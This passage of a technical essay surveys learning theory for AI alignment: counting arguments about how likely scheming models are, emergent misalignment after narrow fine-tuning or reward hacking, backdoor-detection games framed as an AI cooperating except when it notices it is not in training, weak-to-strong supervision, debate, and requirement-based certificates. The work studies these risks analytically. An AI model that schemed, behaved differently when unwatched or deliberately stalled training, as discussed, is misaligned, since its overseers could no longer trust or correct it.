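Belrose and Pope reject the last premise, pointing out that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalise. Suppose a network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, and nearly all the functions that fit the examples are wrong almost everywhere else. A function drawn at random from those that fit would get a new problem right about one time in 20,000. Yet real networks trained on this task do generalise. Networks can also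 learn functions that fail to generalise. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that fitted their training data almost perfectly but did little better than guessing on new cases, and the weights of these networks were close to those that ordinary training finds.

Carlsmith himself puts more trust in a weaker version. It is only that there are many ways to become a schemer, so we should give the possibility substantial weight unless we have some reason to think training avoids it. Belrose and Pope reply that the weaker version would also have led us to predict severe overfitting.

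*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the problem with Bertrand's paradox, in which the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle depends on how the chord is chosen. The probability is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. A "random goal" likewise has no definite meaning until we say how the goal is selected. The post still treats counting as some evidence, which gets weaker the less the count resembles real training.

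In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, defenders of the counting argument replied that we should count settings of the weights, or programs, rather than functions. A simple function leaves many weights or bits free, so more settings or programs produce it, and the count then predicts that networks generalise. This turns the counting argument into an argument about simplicity.

Suppose that a model with the intended goal and a schemer need the same general abilities. Beyond those abilities, specifying the intended goal takes h bits, and specifying the habit of scheming takes s bits. The schemer's own goal requires no extra bits, because any goal will do. If each additional bit halves the probability, schemers as a group are 2^(h−s) times as probable as the intended model. For h = 310, they are about 1,000 times as probable if s = 300, but only about one-thousandth as probable if s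 = 320.

The disagreement is then about s and h, and about whether bits are the right measure. Those who expect s to be small argue that an advanced system can already plan and model its situation, so scheming requires little more. Elliott and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that gathering resources could be simpler to represent than a separate good policy for each of many environments. But deception takes extra computation, because the system has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story. Belrose and Pope add that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour drastically on subtle signs that nobody is watching. They also doubt that a network holds its goal in a separate component that could be replaced without changing its abilities. If a goal is only our summary of many learned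 habits, training does not select among the possible goals being counted.

Existing experiments do not settle which goal is learned when several fit the training data. In the coin game, placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of levels was enough to make most agents seek it, although countless stranger rules would also have fitted those levels. This is evidence against the view that training selects at random among the goals that fit the data. But those agents were incapable of scheming. A capable schemer would also behave correctly in the levels with randomly placed coins, so varied training data would not distinguish it from the intended model.

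Belrose and Pope seem right that we can infer very little from the number of possible goals until we know how training weights them. But their estimate that the probability of spontaneous scheming is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less does not follow from this. Refuting a bad argument for scheming does not show that scheming is unlikely, and an estimate that low needs strong evidence about inductive bias, which their essay covers only briefly.

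### Narrow training with broad effects

In language models, the choice between solutions has visible consequences. Brown and Young cite a paper by Jan Betley and colleagues, published in *Nature* in January 2026, which reports that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave broadly. They also cite a paper that found misbehaviour spread similarly after training on harmless examples of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored.

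A model can fit such training data in at least two ways. It can learn to misbehave only in the narrow task, or to misbehave in general. The general solution may be simpler, even though it changes more of the model's conduct, because it does not have to represent where the misbehaviour should stop. If it has the lower λ and fits equally well, the free-energy formula predicts that a Bayesian learner will favour it.

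Researchers can test this explanation by training a second model with added examples of good behaviour on other tasks, until it misbehaves only on the narrow task, and then comparing the two models' losses and λ on the original data. If the narrow model is simpler and fits just as well, the explanation is wrong. The maze results suggest an additional cause, since what a model learned before fine-tuning may determine which features the new training strengthens. After training on red crosses, agents that already valued red had a much weaker preference for crosses than agents that started from scratch.

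## Limits of computation and of weaker supervisors

The counting argument for the checklists shows that any checklist fitting 1,850 examples is probably good, but it does not limit how long the learner needs to find one. Finding one is quick for checklists, but for some other classes no known method finishes in a reasonable time, even with plenty of data.

### Enough data but too little time

A class of rules over n yes/no features is *efficiently PAC learnable* if some algorithm meets the PAC guarantee for every distribution and every true rule in the class, and runs in time polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) takes this definition from a textbook by Kearns and Vazirani. The algorithm must return a rule that is quick to evaluate, but this rule need not belong to the class.

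That freedom can make a hard problem easy. Suppose the mouse fails in any maze that meets every condition on at least one of three lists, such as "long, and without landmarks". This rule is a *three-term DNF formula* (DNF stands for disjunctive normal form). Each list can require, forbid or ignore each of the n features, so there are at most 27ⁿ formulas. For n = 20 and ε = δ = 0.01, the realisable bound shows that about 7,100 examples are enough. But trying all 27²⁰ formulas at a billion per second would take over a trillion years.

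Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant showed in 1988 that cleverer searches probably don't help in general if the learner must return a three-term formula. Their proof turns a colouring problem into a learning problem. Take n points, some of them joined by lines, and ask whether three colours are enough to give joined points different colours. Each point becomes a feature, and the examples are as follows:

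- For each point, a positive example has every feature except that point's.
- For each line, a negative example has every feature except those of the line's two ends.

If a colouring exists, the red list can require the features of all points that are not red, and the other two lists can follow the same rule. A red point's example then satisfies the red list. A line's example satisfies no list, because the line's two ends have different colours. Conversely, any formula that fits the examples gives a colouring if each point takes the colour of a list that its example satisfies. If two joined points shared a list, that list could not depend on either point's feature, so the line's example would wrongly satisfy it too. An efficient learner restricted to three-term formulas could therefore solve the colouring problem efficiently, along with a huge family of other problems that most computer scientists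 believe have no efficient solution.

The difficulty disappears if the learner may return a rule of another form. "(a and b) or (c and d)" means the same as "(a or c) and (a or d) and (b or c) and (b or d)". In the same way, three lists expand into clauses with at most three alternatives each. With 20 features there are only 9,920 such clauses, excluding those that are always true. The learner starts with all of them and deletes every clause that some positive example violates, which takes a computer moments. This approach needs more data, because the larger class has 2⁹⁹²⁰ rules and the same bound gives about 690,000 examples.

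For other classes, changing the form of the learner's answer doesn't help. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved that if *discrete cube roots* are hard to compute, no efficient algorithm learns the class of polynomial-size Boolean formulas, whatever form its answer takes. If N is the product of two suitable secret primes, and y is the remainder when x³ is divided by N, then x is the discrete cube root of y. With N = 55 and x = 7, x³ is 343 and y is 13. Computing y from x is easy, but nobody knows a fast way to recover x from y when N is large and the primes are unknown.

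Suppose the task is to predict one binary digit of x from y. Someone who knows the primes can write the correct rule as a fairly small formula if the input also lists certain powers of y. The class therefore contains the rule, and a moderate number of examples is enough to identify it. But the examples reveal nothing secret, because anyone can make them by picking values of x and cubing them. Anyone with a fast learner could therefore use them to compute cube roots without the primes, and some encryption is secure only if this is infeasible.

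These worst-case results show that every efficient learner fails on some problem in the class, but not how often such problems arise. Photographs and ordinary text were not designed to hide a secret key, as some hard problems are. Whether a class is efficiently learnable can also depend on the distribution or the kind of data. According to Christiano and colleagues, small decision trees are efficiently learnable if the learner may choose the inputs whose labels it sees, but it is apparently unknown whether they are from uniformly random examples. Hardness theorems are thus a good reason not to expect a guarantee for every task, but weak evidence about any particular network.

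### Can checking be cheaper than training?

A client who buys a trained model would like to check it without repeating the training. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) calls its version of this problem *PAC verification*. A verifier has a few random examples and exchanges messages with an untrusted prover, who claims to have a good rule. If the prover is honest, the verifier must, with probability at least 1 − δ, end up with a rule whose loss is within ε of the best in the class. If the prover is dishonest, the verifier must with the same probability either reject or end up with such a rule, even if the prover has unlimited computing power.

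If the class contains a perfect rule, the verifier only has to test the proposed rule on fresh examples. It needs on the order of 1/ε² of them, regardless of the VC dimension d. Without a perfect rule, this test is not enough. A rule that errs on 15 per cent of cases might be the best in its class or far worse than the best, so the prover also has to show that no other rule in the class does much better.

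For some classes, a short certificate can show this. Suppose each rule predicts that the mouse will fail if the shortest path is longer than some threshold. The prover points out that in 15 per cent of mazes the path is under 10 steps and the mouse fails, while in another 15 per cent the path is over 10 steps and the mouse succeeds. A threshold of 10 or more gets all of those short mazes wrong, and a lower threshold gets all of those long mazes wrong. Every threshold therefore errs at least 15 per cent of the time, and the verifier only has to check the two frequencies.

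Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to rules made of d separate thresholds. Learning such a rule takes a number of examples of order d, but the verifier needs only about √d, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million thresholds, √d is 1,000. The verifier needs fewer examples because the prover states how the errors are distributed, and the verifier tests whether its own examples fit that distribution instead of estimating the errors around each threshold separately. The guarantee is looser, though, since the accepted rule may have up to twice the lowest loss in the class, plus ε.

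There are limits to how far verification can reduce the number of examples needed. Mutreja and Shafer (2022), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, prove that verification needs at least order √d/ε² examples for classes of VC dimension d, and Goldwasser and colleagues construct a class for which it needs about as many examples as learning does. But a verifier can also benefit by using data that is easier to obtain. For a broad class that includes decision trees, the verifier has only random examples, while the prover looks up the labels of inputs that the verifier chooses. The verifier includes some inputs whose labels it already knows, so it can catch a prover that gives false labels. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) gives protocols for further classes of Boolean functions.

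A client could instead demand proof that the company ran the promised training program. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this would not show that the model is good, because the data may have been poor or the training may have got stuck. PAC verification does establish that the loss is low, but only on the distribution the verifier samples from, so the corner-seeking mouse could still pass.

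### Detecting a rare change in behaviour

Average loss barely changes when a system behaves abnormally on only a few inputs. Christiano and colleagues study when a defender can detect that a given input is one of those few. In their game, an attacker picks an ordinary rule f from a known class, and then an input x* is drawn at random. The attacker replaces f with another rule f* from the class that gives a different answer at x* but differs from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability ½, and must say which pair it received.

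With unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed probability of being right is 1 minus a constant times dε, or ½, whichever is higher, where d is again the VC dimension. Detection is therefore reliable when ε is much smaller than 1/d. Rarer changes are easier to detect because the defender can collect more examples without encountering an altered one.

The defender's method is to relearn the rule:

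1. Label a sample of random inputs using the rule it received, and make the sample small enough that it probably contains no altered inputs.
2. Use a learning algorithm to predict the answer at the suspicious input from this sample.
3. Repeat with fresh samples, and raise the alarm if most predictions disagree with the rule's actual answer.

For the checklists, d is 20. If ε is 1 in 100,000, samples of about 20,000 inputs are small enough, and the proof limits the defender's probability of error to about 0.3 per cent. The method fails when ε is as large as 1/d. If there are only d possible inputs, all equally likely, and the class shatters them, changing the answer at one input produces another rule in the class that looks just as normal as the original.

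The general prediction method in this proof takes exponential time. If the class is efficiently PAC learnable, the defender can use the efficient learner instead, so efficient learning implies efficient detection. The converse seems to be false. Christiano and colleagues have a counterexample, but it is artificial and relies on an idealised source of random answers. They conjecture that a more realistic one exists, and UK AISI lists this conjecture as an open problem.

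Decision trees show how detection can be faster than learning. A tree asks one yes/no question after another until it reaches an answer, and a random input reaches any particular answer at depth k with probability 2⁻ᵏ. In a tree with 1,000 possible answers, at most about 0.05 per cent of random inputs go deeper than 20 questions. Suppose the original tree and an altered one give different answers to an input x*, after k and k′ questions respectively. They then disagree on every input that gives the same replies to all these questions, which is a share of at least 2^−(k+k′). If they disagree on less than one input in 2⁴⁰, about a trillion, k and k′ can't both be 20 or less. For a random x*, k is rarely more than 20, so k′ usually must be. The defender can therefore check for tampering without any examples, by counting the questions the tree asks and raising the alarm if there are more than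 20.

No such guarantee is available for programs in general. Under common cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing when the class contains all polynomial-size circuits.

Christiano and colleagues study this game as an analogy for an AI system that cooperates except when it notices that it is not in training. They acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect because the trigger in the game is random, whereas a trained system's exceptions would come from its architecture and data. Relearning the system's behaviour could reproduce those exceptions, since a similar process created them. They find it more promising to inspect how a system reaches its answer, as with the tree, but they have few examples of this. Unlike the defender in the game, real developers can examine the whole training process.

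### Learning from a weaker supervisor

If people can't judge everything an advanced system does, the system has to learn from judgements that are sometimes wrong. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI imitated this situation by fine-tuning GPT-4 on labels from the much weaker GPT-2. GPT-4 did better than its supervisor on a variety of tasks, an effect called *weak-to-strong generalisation*, but not as well as when it learned from correct labels.

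Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain it for tasks with numerical answers. Let f be the true function, w the supervisor's function and S the set of functions that the stronger model, the student, can learn. The student picks s, the member of S with the lowest average squared difference from w. Suppose that

- S contains f, so the problem is realisable, and
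- S is *convex*, meaning that if it contains two functions, it also contains every weighted average of them.

Then

E[(s − f)²] ≤ E[(w − f)²] − E[(s − w)²].

The student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the *misfit*, which is how far the student's predictions are from the labels it learned from.

The proof is short. Because S is convex, it contains s + t(f − s) for every t between 0 and 1. None of these functions can be closer to w than s is, so

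E[(s − w + t(f − s))²] ≥ E[(s − w)²].

Expanding the left-hand side and subtracting E[(s − w)²] leaves

2t · E[(s − w)(f − s)] + t² · E[(f − s)²] ≥ 0.

Dividing by t and letting t approach zero gives E[(s − w)(f − s)] ≥ 0. Since w − f = (w − s) + (s − f), we also have

E[(w − f)²] = E[(w − s)²] + E[(s − f)²] + 2 · E[(s − w)(f − s)].

The last term is not negative, and dropping it gives the result.

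Suppose an essay deserves 2 if it is well argued and −2 if it is not. The supervisor's marks for argument are too close to zero, and it also favours long essays. The student can represent only the quality of the argument, so it can only learn to give some mark c to well-argued essays and −c to the others. If the four combinations of argument quality and length are equally common, the closest fit to the supervisor's marks is c = 1.5.

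| Essay | True mark | Supervisor | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well argued, long | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Well argued, short | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Badly argued, long | −2 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Badly argued, short | −2 | −2.5 | −1.5 |

The student's mean squared error is 0.25, which equals the supervisor's error of 1.25 minus the misfit of 1. The student has dropped the supervisor's bias towards long essays because it can't represent length, but it has copied the excessive caution. If it could also represent length, it would reproduce the supervisor's marks perfectly and be no more accurate than the supervisor. More ability therefore does not help if it lets the student model its supervisor's mistakes. The same difficulty arises with the evaluation simulator, which predicts what the evaluator believes instead of what is true.

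Convexity holds if developers train only the network's last layer, but generally not if they train the whole network. Without convexity, the student can do worse than its supervisor. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 0, the supervisor answers 1.2, and the student can output only 0 or 2. A student trained to match the supervisor outputs 2, because 2 is closer to 1.2 than 0 is. Its squared error is then 4, compared with the supervisor's 1.44.

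The result also fails if the student can't represent the truth. In simulations, Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models, so a two-layer network learned from an eight-layer one. The misfit then measured how much accuracy the student lost. The same happened without the swap when both networks were pre-trained on very little data, because the smaller network had learned more useful features. If the student can only approximate the truth closely, the bound has an extra term. Having a finite number of labels adds further terms, which halve only when the number of labels grows sixteenfold.

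Developers can measure the misfit without knowing any true answers, but they can't read it as an improvement unless they know that the student can represent the truth, and the labels alone don't show this. In a test on predicting a property of molecules, Charikar and colleagues trained a copy of the same student on each of eight supervisors' labels. The copy with the lowest value of supervisor's error minus misfit was the most accurate. But its error was 1.07, above the realisable bound of 0.90, and calculating the supervisor's error required true answers.

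In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extend the result to other losses, including cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. To relax the convexity assumption, they let the student be a weighted average of k models. The gain is then guaranteed only up to an extra error term that shrinks to zero as k grows, so a single model trained in the usual way may have no guaranteed gain. AISI still asks for theory and experiments on when weak-to-strong methods work, how large the remaining errors are, and whether an adversary could exploit them.

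### What debate guarantees

Debate is meant to strengthen the supervisor. One AI system defends an answer by breaking it into smaller claims, another challenges it, and a person judges only a small claim at the end. This can fail when finding the false claim takes too much computation. For example, a dishonest debater might defend the claim that a huge number is prime by dividing the possible factors into many intervals and claiming that each contains no factor. Both debaters can quickly test that the number is not prime, but neither can find an interval that contains a factor, so the honest one can't say which smaller claim is false.

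In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), the challenger, called the *estimator*, instead gives a probability for each claim. The *prover* must then pick a claim and say whether its probability is too high or too low. If neither can find the flaw, the prover can't reliably gain by hiding it. The theorem, as corrected in July 2026, guarantees correct answers to more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions, or 95 per cent for ε = 0.01.

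For this to hold, the prover must be able to answer all the smaller claims correctly, and the argument must be *stable*, meaning that if each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most e, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ · e, for some modest number ρ. The claim that most studies support a drug has ρ = 4 when two thirds of them do, and a proof with 100 essential steps has ρ = 100. The theorem allows these conditions to fail on at most a share ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, where d is now the number of times the argument is broken down. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, that is about 0.004 per cent. The theorem also assumes that the human judgements at the end are correct.

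Training is assumed to reach an approximate *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which the estimator responds almost as well as possible to the prover's strategy, and the prover's strategy is almost the best one given such responses. In the example, "almost" means within 0.00004 on a scale from −1 to 1. UK AISI notes that learning theory guarantees convergence to a near-optimum only for convex problems, and training a neural network is not a convex problem. A model might also deliberately prevent convergence by never trying the strategies that training would reinforce.

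## Treating alignment as generalisation across requirements

The debate theorem assumes that the final human judgements are correct, and a reward model learns whatever errors its judges make. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that no single measure will capture everything people want from a complex system. In October 2026 they published an alternative called *Aligned-PAC learning*, which uses a large collection of specific requirements instead.

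### Requirements instead of one objective

A *requirement* consists of a loss ℓ, a distribution D of examples and a threshold τ. A policy h meets the requirement if its expected loss is no higher than the threshold:

E[ℓ(h, x)] ≤ τ, with x drawn from D.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call this triple a "proxy", but it is not the same thing as a proxy goal. The requirements themselves come from a distribution T. The aim is to find the policy that is least likely to violate a requirement drawn at random, which means minimising

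P(E[ℓ(h, x)] > τ), with (ℓ, D, τ) drawn from T and x from D.

More generally, a function L(u, τ) can score each requirement from the policy's expected loss u and the threshold τ, and the learner minimises the average of L over T. If L is 1 when u > τ and 0 otherwise, this average is the probability of a violation. When T always produces the same requirement and L(u, τ) = u, the average is the expected loss, as in ordinary PAC learning.

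The main example is a neural network that learns to drive by imitating people. Many people roll through stop signs where the law requires a full stop, so a perfect imitator would break the law. A good average loss can also hide dangerous errors in rare scenes. Suppose an obstacle appears in one scene in 100,000, and the recorded drivers always steer round it. Model A assigns a probability of 50 per cent to steering round it, and model B assigns 99.9 per cent. With the logarithmic loss, A's loss is 0.69 in each of these scenes and B's is 0.001, but averaged over all scenes the difference is only 0.000007. If A's loss on ordinary roads is lower by 0.001, A has the better average, although it hits about half of the obstacles.

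With separate requirements, the designers can test how a model handles obstacles separately from ordinary driving. They choose a distribution in which every scene contains an obstacle, a loss equal to the probability of a collision, and a threshold such as 1 per cent. A fails this requirement and B meets it. Once both models meet the requirement for ordinary driving, A gains no advantage by imitating people more closely. Similarly, the corner-seeking mouse would fail a requirement whose mazes all have their cheese away from the corner.

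However, averaging over requirements can still hide failures. If T contains 1,000 equally likely requirements and only one concerns obstacles, model A's probability of a violation may be just 0.001. A collision also counts no more than an uncomfortable turn unless the designers give the obstacle requirement a higher probability in T, and to do that they have to decide how much each requirement matters.

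### Two sample sizes

The learner receives n requirements drawn independently from T, each with its loss and threshold. It can then draw up to m examples in total from their distributions, choosing which requirement to sample as it goes. With more examples, the learner can estimate more precisely how well a policy meets these n requirements, but only more requirements can show it whether the policy meets others. It cannot judge a policy's behaviour at stop signs, for instance, from a million scenes with obstacles. In practice n is probably harder to increase than m, because each new requirement needs a loss, a threshold and a source of suitable situations.

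### Estimating the mis-alignment gap

Suppose developers have already trained a policy and want to know whether its success extends to the rest of T. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua first use a smoother score, the squared excess over the threshold:

L(u, τ) = (u − τ)² if u > τ, and 0 otherwise.

All losses and thresholds lie between 0 and 1. Let R be the policy's average score over T, and R_tr its average score over the training requirements. The *mis-alignment gap* is R − R_tr. A large positive gap means that the policy does much worse over T than on the training requirements. A small gap is reassuring only if R_tr is also small, because a policy that violates every requirement by the same amount has a gap of zero.

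The direct way to estimate the gap is to draw N new requirements from T and N from the training list, test each on k fresh examples, and subtract one average score from the other. The estimate is within ε of the true gap, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

N ≥ 8 · ln(4/δ) / ε² and k ≥ 1/ε.

For ε = δ = 0.05, this takes about 14,000 new requirements and 561,000 examples. The number of examples grows as 1/ε³.

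The number of examples per requirement has to grow because the estimated scores are biased. Suppose a policy's loss is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the threshold is ½. The expected loss equals the threshold, so the true score is 0. With two examples, the average loss is 1 a quarter of the time, which gives a score of ¼, and otherwise the score is 0. The average score is therefore 1/16. Averages below the threshold also score 0, so they don't offset the averages above it. With k examples the bias in this case is 1/(8k). Testing more requirements makes the estimate more precise but doesn't reduce this bias.

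The *multilevel* method makes many cheap tests and then estimates how much more thorough tests would change the result. At level 0, it tests many requirements on one example each. At level j, it tests fewer requirements on 2ʲ examples each, splits these into two halves with average losses A and B, and computes the correction

Δⱼ = L((A + B)/2, τ) − (L(A, τ) + L(B, τ))/2.

On average, this is the change in the score from doubling the number of examples from 2ʲ⁻¹ to 2ʲ. Adding the averages from all levels therefore gives the same expected result as testing every requirement with the number of examples used at the highest level. In the case above, level 0 gives an average score of 1/8. At level 1, the correction is 0 − (¼ + 0)/2 = −1/8 when the two losses differ, which happens half the time, and 0 when they agree. The average correction is −1/16, so the total is 1/16, the same as with two examples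 for every requirement.

The method saves examples because most of the chance error cancels between the halves and the whole. The variance of the corrections shrinks at least as fast as 1/4ʲ, while each correction takes only 2ʲ examples, so the higher levels need far fewer requirements. The total number of examples is of order ln(1/δ)/ε². Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that no method can improve on this order in general, for examples or for new requirements. The limit on requirements holds even when the exact score of each one drawn is known, because the average over T must still be estimated from a sample.

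Despite this rate, the multilevel method does not save examples in ordinary cases. With the settings used in the proof and ε = δ = 0.05, it takes about 17 million examples and 4 million new requirements, far more than the direct method. For δ = 0.05, it uses fewer examples only when ε is below about 0.0015, although a developer could probably find better settings. An error of 0.05 is also large for a squared score. A policy that exceeds every threshold by 0.2 has a score of only 0.04, so an estimate with that error may not distinguish it from a policy that meets every requirement.

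### A certificate for passing every test

A simpler test draws a number of requirements from T, tests the policy on fresh examples from each, and accepts it only if its average loss is within the threshold every time. Suppose the test uses at least

2 · ln(1/δ) / ε requirements, with ln 2 / (2γ²) examples for each.

Then a policy that violates more than a fraction ε of T by more than a margin γ passes with probability at most δ.

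For ε = δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, the formulas give 119.8 and 34.7, which round up to 120 requirements with 35 examples each, or 4,200 examples in all. To check this, suppose a policy violates more than 5 per cent of requirements by more than 0.1. By Hoeffding's inequality, 35 examples detect such a violation with probability at least 1 − exp(−2 · 35 · 0.1²), about 0.50. Each requirement drawn therefore reveals a violation with probability at least 0.025, and the probability that none of the 120 does is less than 5 per cent. The number of requirements grows only as 1/ε because one detected violation is enough to reject the policy.

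A policy that satisfies the certificate's conditions may still fail badly on one in 20 requirements, possibly the most important ones. It may also exceed all the other thresholds by up to 0.1, so a collision rate of 11 per cent is within the margin for the obstacle requirement, whose threshold is 1 per cent. Reducing the margin γ to 0.01 raises the number of examples per requirement from 35 to 3,466.

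Passing also doesn't mean that the policy has a 95 per cent probability of being good, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out. Suppose developers test 1,000 policies, of which 10 are good and always pass. If each of the other 990 has a 5 per cent probability of passing, about 50 of them will pass, so about five in six of the policies that pass are bad. If the developers use the results to choose or improve a policy, they need new requirements to test the final version.

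The test can also reject a good policy. Suppose each of the 120 requirements allows a failure rate of 1 per cent. With 35 examples per requirement, a single failure is a rate of nearly 3 per cent, so the policy must succeed on all 4,200 examples to pass. A policy that fails only 0.1 per cent of the time passes with probability 0.999⁴²⁰⁰, or about 1.5 per cent.

### Proxy-boosting

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also propose a training method, *proxy-boosting*. It adapts boosting, in which a learner trains a series of rules and puts more weight each time on the cases that earlier rules got wrong. Here the weights are on requirements. The method depends on two assumptions:

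- Some available policy meets almost every requirement in T with room to spare, meaning that its expected loss is at least γ below the threshold.
- For any weights on the n training requirements, the developers can train a policy whose weighted average loss is within ξ of the lowest possible, where ξ is less than γ. This must hold for the true expected losses, not just for the training examples.

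Together they ensure that each trained policy's weighted average loss is at least ρ = γ − ξ below the weighted average of the thresholds. The method then works as follows:

1. Give all n training requirements equal weight.
2. Train a policy to minimise the weighted average loss.
3. Test the policy on one fresh example from each requirement, and let v be the loss minus the threshold.
4. Multiply each requirement's weight by exp(ρv/2), then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
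5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are B policies. In use, pick one of them at random for each episode.

If the policies kept violating one requirement, its weight would grow exponentially until it dominated the average. The next policy would then have to meet it. The theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the ensemble's expected loss is at least ρ/4 below the threshold for every training requirement if

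B ≥ 32 · ln((n + 1)/δ) / ρ².

With 120 requirements, δ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, this is about 25,000 policies. That would be impossible for a large language model, though fewer policies might be enough in practice.

The guarantee covers the average over the random choice of policy, not each policy separately. Suppose two requirements both have a threshold of 0.3. One policy has a loss of 0 on the first and 0.5 on the second, and another policy has the reverse. Choosing between them with equal probability gives an expected loss of 0.25 on both requirements, although neither policy meets both. An ensemble in which one policy in 100 hits every obstacle could also meet a collision threshold of 1 per cent.

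Boosting theory has long linked doing well on weighted averages of requirements to meeting every requirement at once. *Weak Learnability = Linear Separability* (Shalev-Shwartz and Singer, 2008) derives this link for classification from von Neumann's minimax theorem. If, for every weighting of the examples, some simple rule beats chance by a margin, then some weighted vote of the rules gets every example right. Proxy-boosting needs only the corresponding slack of ρ at each step, so it could work even if no single policy met all the requirements. It cannot work if the requirements conflict, for instance if one is near-perfect imitation of drivers at stop signs and another is a full stop.

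### How many requirements does a learner need?

Proxy-boosting guarantees success only on the requirements used in training. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that the main open question is how many training requirements are enough for success on the rest of T. They note that simple bounds exist for a finite class of policies if the learner knows each expected loss exactly. The counting argument for the checklists then applies, with requirements in place of examples. If there are 2²⁰ policies and one of them meets all of 1,850 randomly drawn requirements, we can be 99 per cent confident that it violates at most 1 per cent of T. The argument gives no useful bound for a large neural network, for the same reason as in ordinary learning.

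Several older theories answer parts of the question. In *constrained learning*, each requirement already has its own loss, distribution and threshold, but the list is fixed, so there are no unseen requirements. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, proved that a class with bounded losses is learnable under such constraints exactly when it is learnable without them. The learner needs on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples for each requirement, where d is the VC dimension. They also allow constraints on individual cases instead of averages, which the learner must satisfy in all but a fraction ε of cases. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) continues this work on pointwise constraints, which would help with rare failures that a requirement's average loss can hide.

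*Multi-distribution learning* looks for one rule that does well on the worst of k given distributions. The method in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) needs (d + k)/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors, and *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) reaches nearly the same rate. With d = 20, k = 120 and ε = 0.05, that is 56,000 examples before constants, compared with 960,000 for learning each distribution separately. The method must choose during training which distributions to sample, and it returns a randomised rule. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues prove that a learner restricted to a single fixed rule from the class needs far more examples, which is a reason to accept ensembles like the one in proxy-boosting. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) shows that about √k rounds of sampling,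 or about 11 for 120 distributions, are enough for a nearly optimal number of examples.

Some theories do cover unseen cases. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011; first appeared in 2000) describes a learner that draws tasks from a distribution and then examples from each task. It looks for a hypothesis class, such as a set of shared features, that will also suit new tasks. In one experiment Baxter describes, a similarity measure trained on 400 Japanese characters helped recognise 2,600 others. But the learner gets examples of each new task and fits a new rule to them, while a deployed AI system has to meet an unseen requirement with the policy it already has. Baxter's bound also requires over 500,000 tasks at ε = δ = 0.05.

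*Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) is a closer predecessor, though Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua do not cite it. The paper treats training and test settings, such as photographs from different wildlife cameras, as draws from one distribution. The learner chooses a rule whose loss will be below some level t in, say, 95 per cent of settings, and makes t as low as possible. The paper proves uniform convergence to unseen settings, a kind of result Aligned-PAC lacks. However, all its settings use the same loss function, and a tight bound needs many settings.

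The certificate also resembles existing results. In the *scenario approach*, described in *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (2019), an engineer samples constraints at random and finds the best solution that satisfies them all. For convex problems, theorems give the number of sampled constraints needed to keep the probability of violating a new one below ε. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, extend the approach to policies such as a drone's flight plan. They set aside some sampled weather conditions for verification, estimate the policy's performance in each from a limited number of flights, and bound the risk that it does worse than a stated level in new conditions. Aligned-PAC is therefore novel mostly in letting the loss, the distribution and the threshold all vary at once, and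 in presenting alignment in these terms.

### Can developers sample what people want?

All these guarantees are relative to T, so they require T to represent what people want. Unlike the guarantee of Laidlaw and colleagues for correlated rewards, they do not require a single true reward. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that it is much easier to state many specific requirements than one complete objective, and that engineers of self-driving cars already write such requirements by hand. This seems right, but the requirements that engineers happen to think of are not a random sample from anything. As of 7 October 2026, the paper seems to have no published response.

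Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI system could generate the requirements. A fixed generator defines a distribution, and its outputs can be independent. They acknowledge that the generated set may contain many near-duplicates and omit important matters. Suppose 99 per cent of the requirements for a chat assistant concern tone and formatting, and the rest concern dangerous advice. An assistant that violates every requirement about dangerous advice violates only 1 per cent of T, and its probability of passing the test of 120 requirements can be as high as 0.99¹²⁰, or about 30 per cent. The certificate would still be correct, since it allows violations of up to 5 per cent.

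Near-duplicates can also make the sample less independent than it looks. Suppose the 120 requirements are 12 variants of each of 10 randomly chosen templates, and the assistant fails every variant of 5 per cent of all templates. The probability that the sample includes none of the failed templates is 0.95¹⁰, about 60 per cent. With 120 randomly chosen templates, it would be 0.2 per cent.

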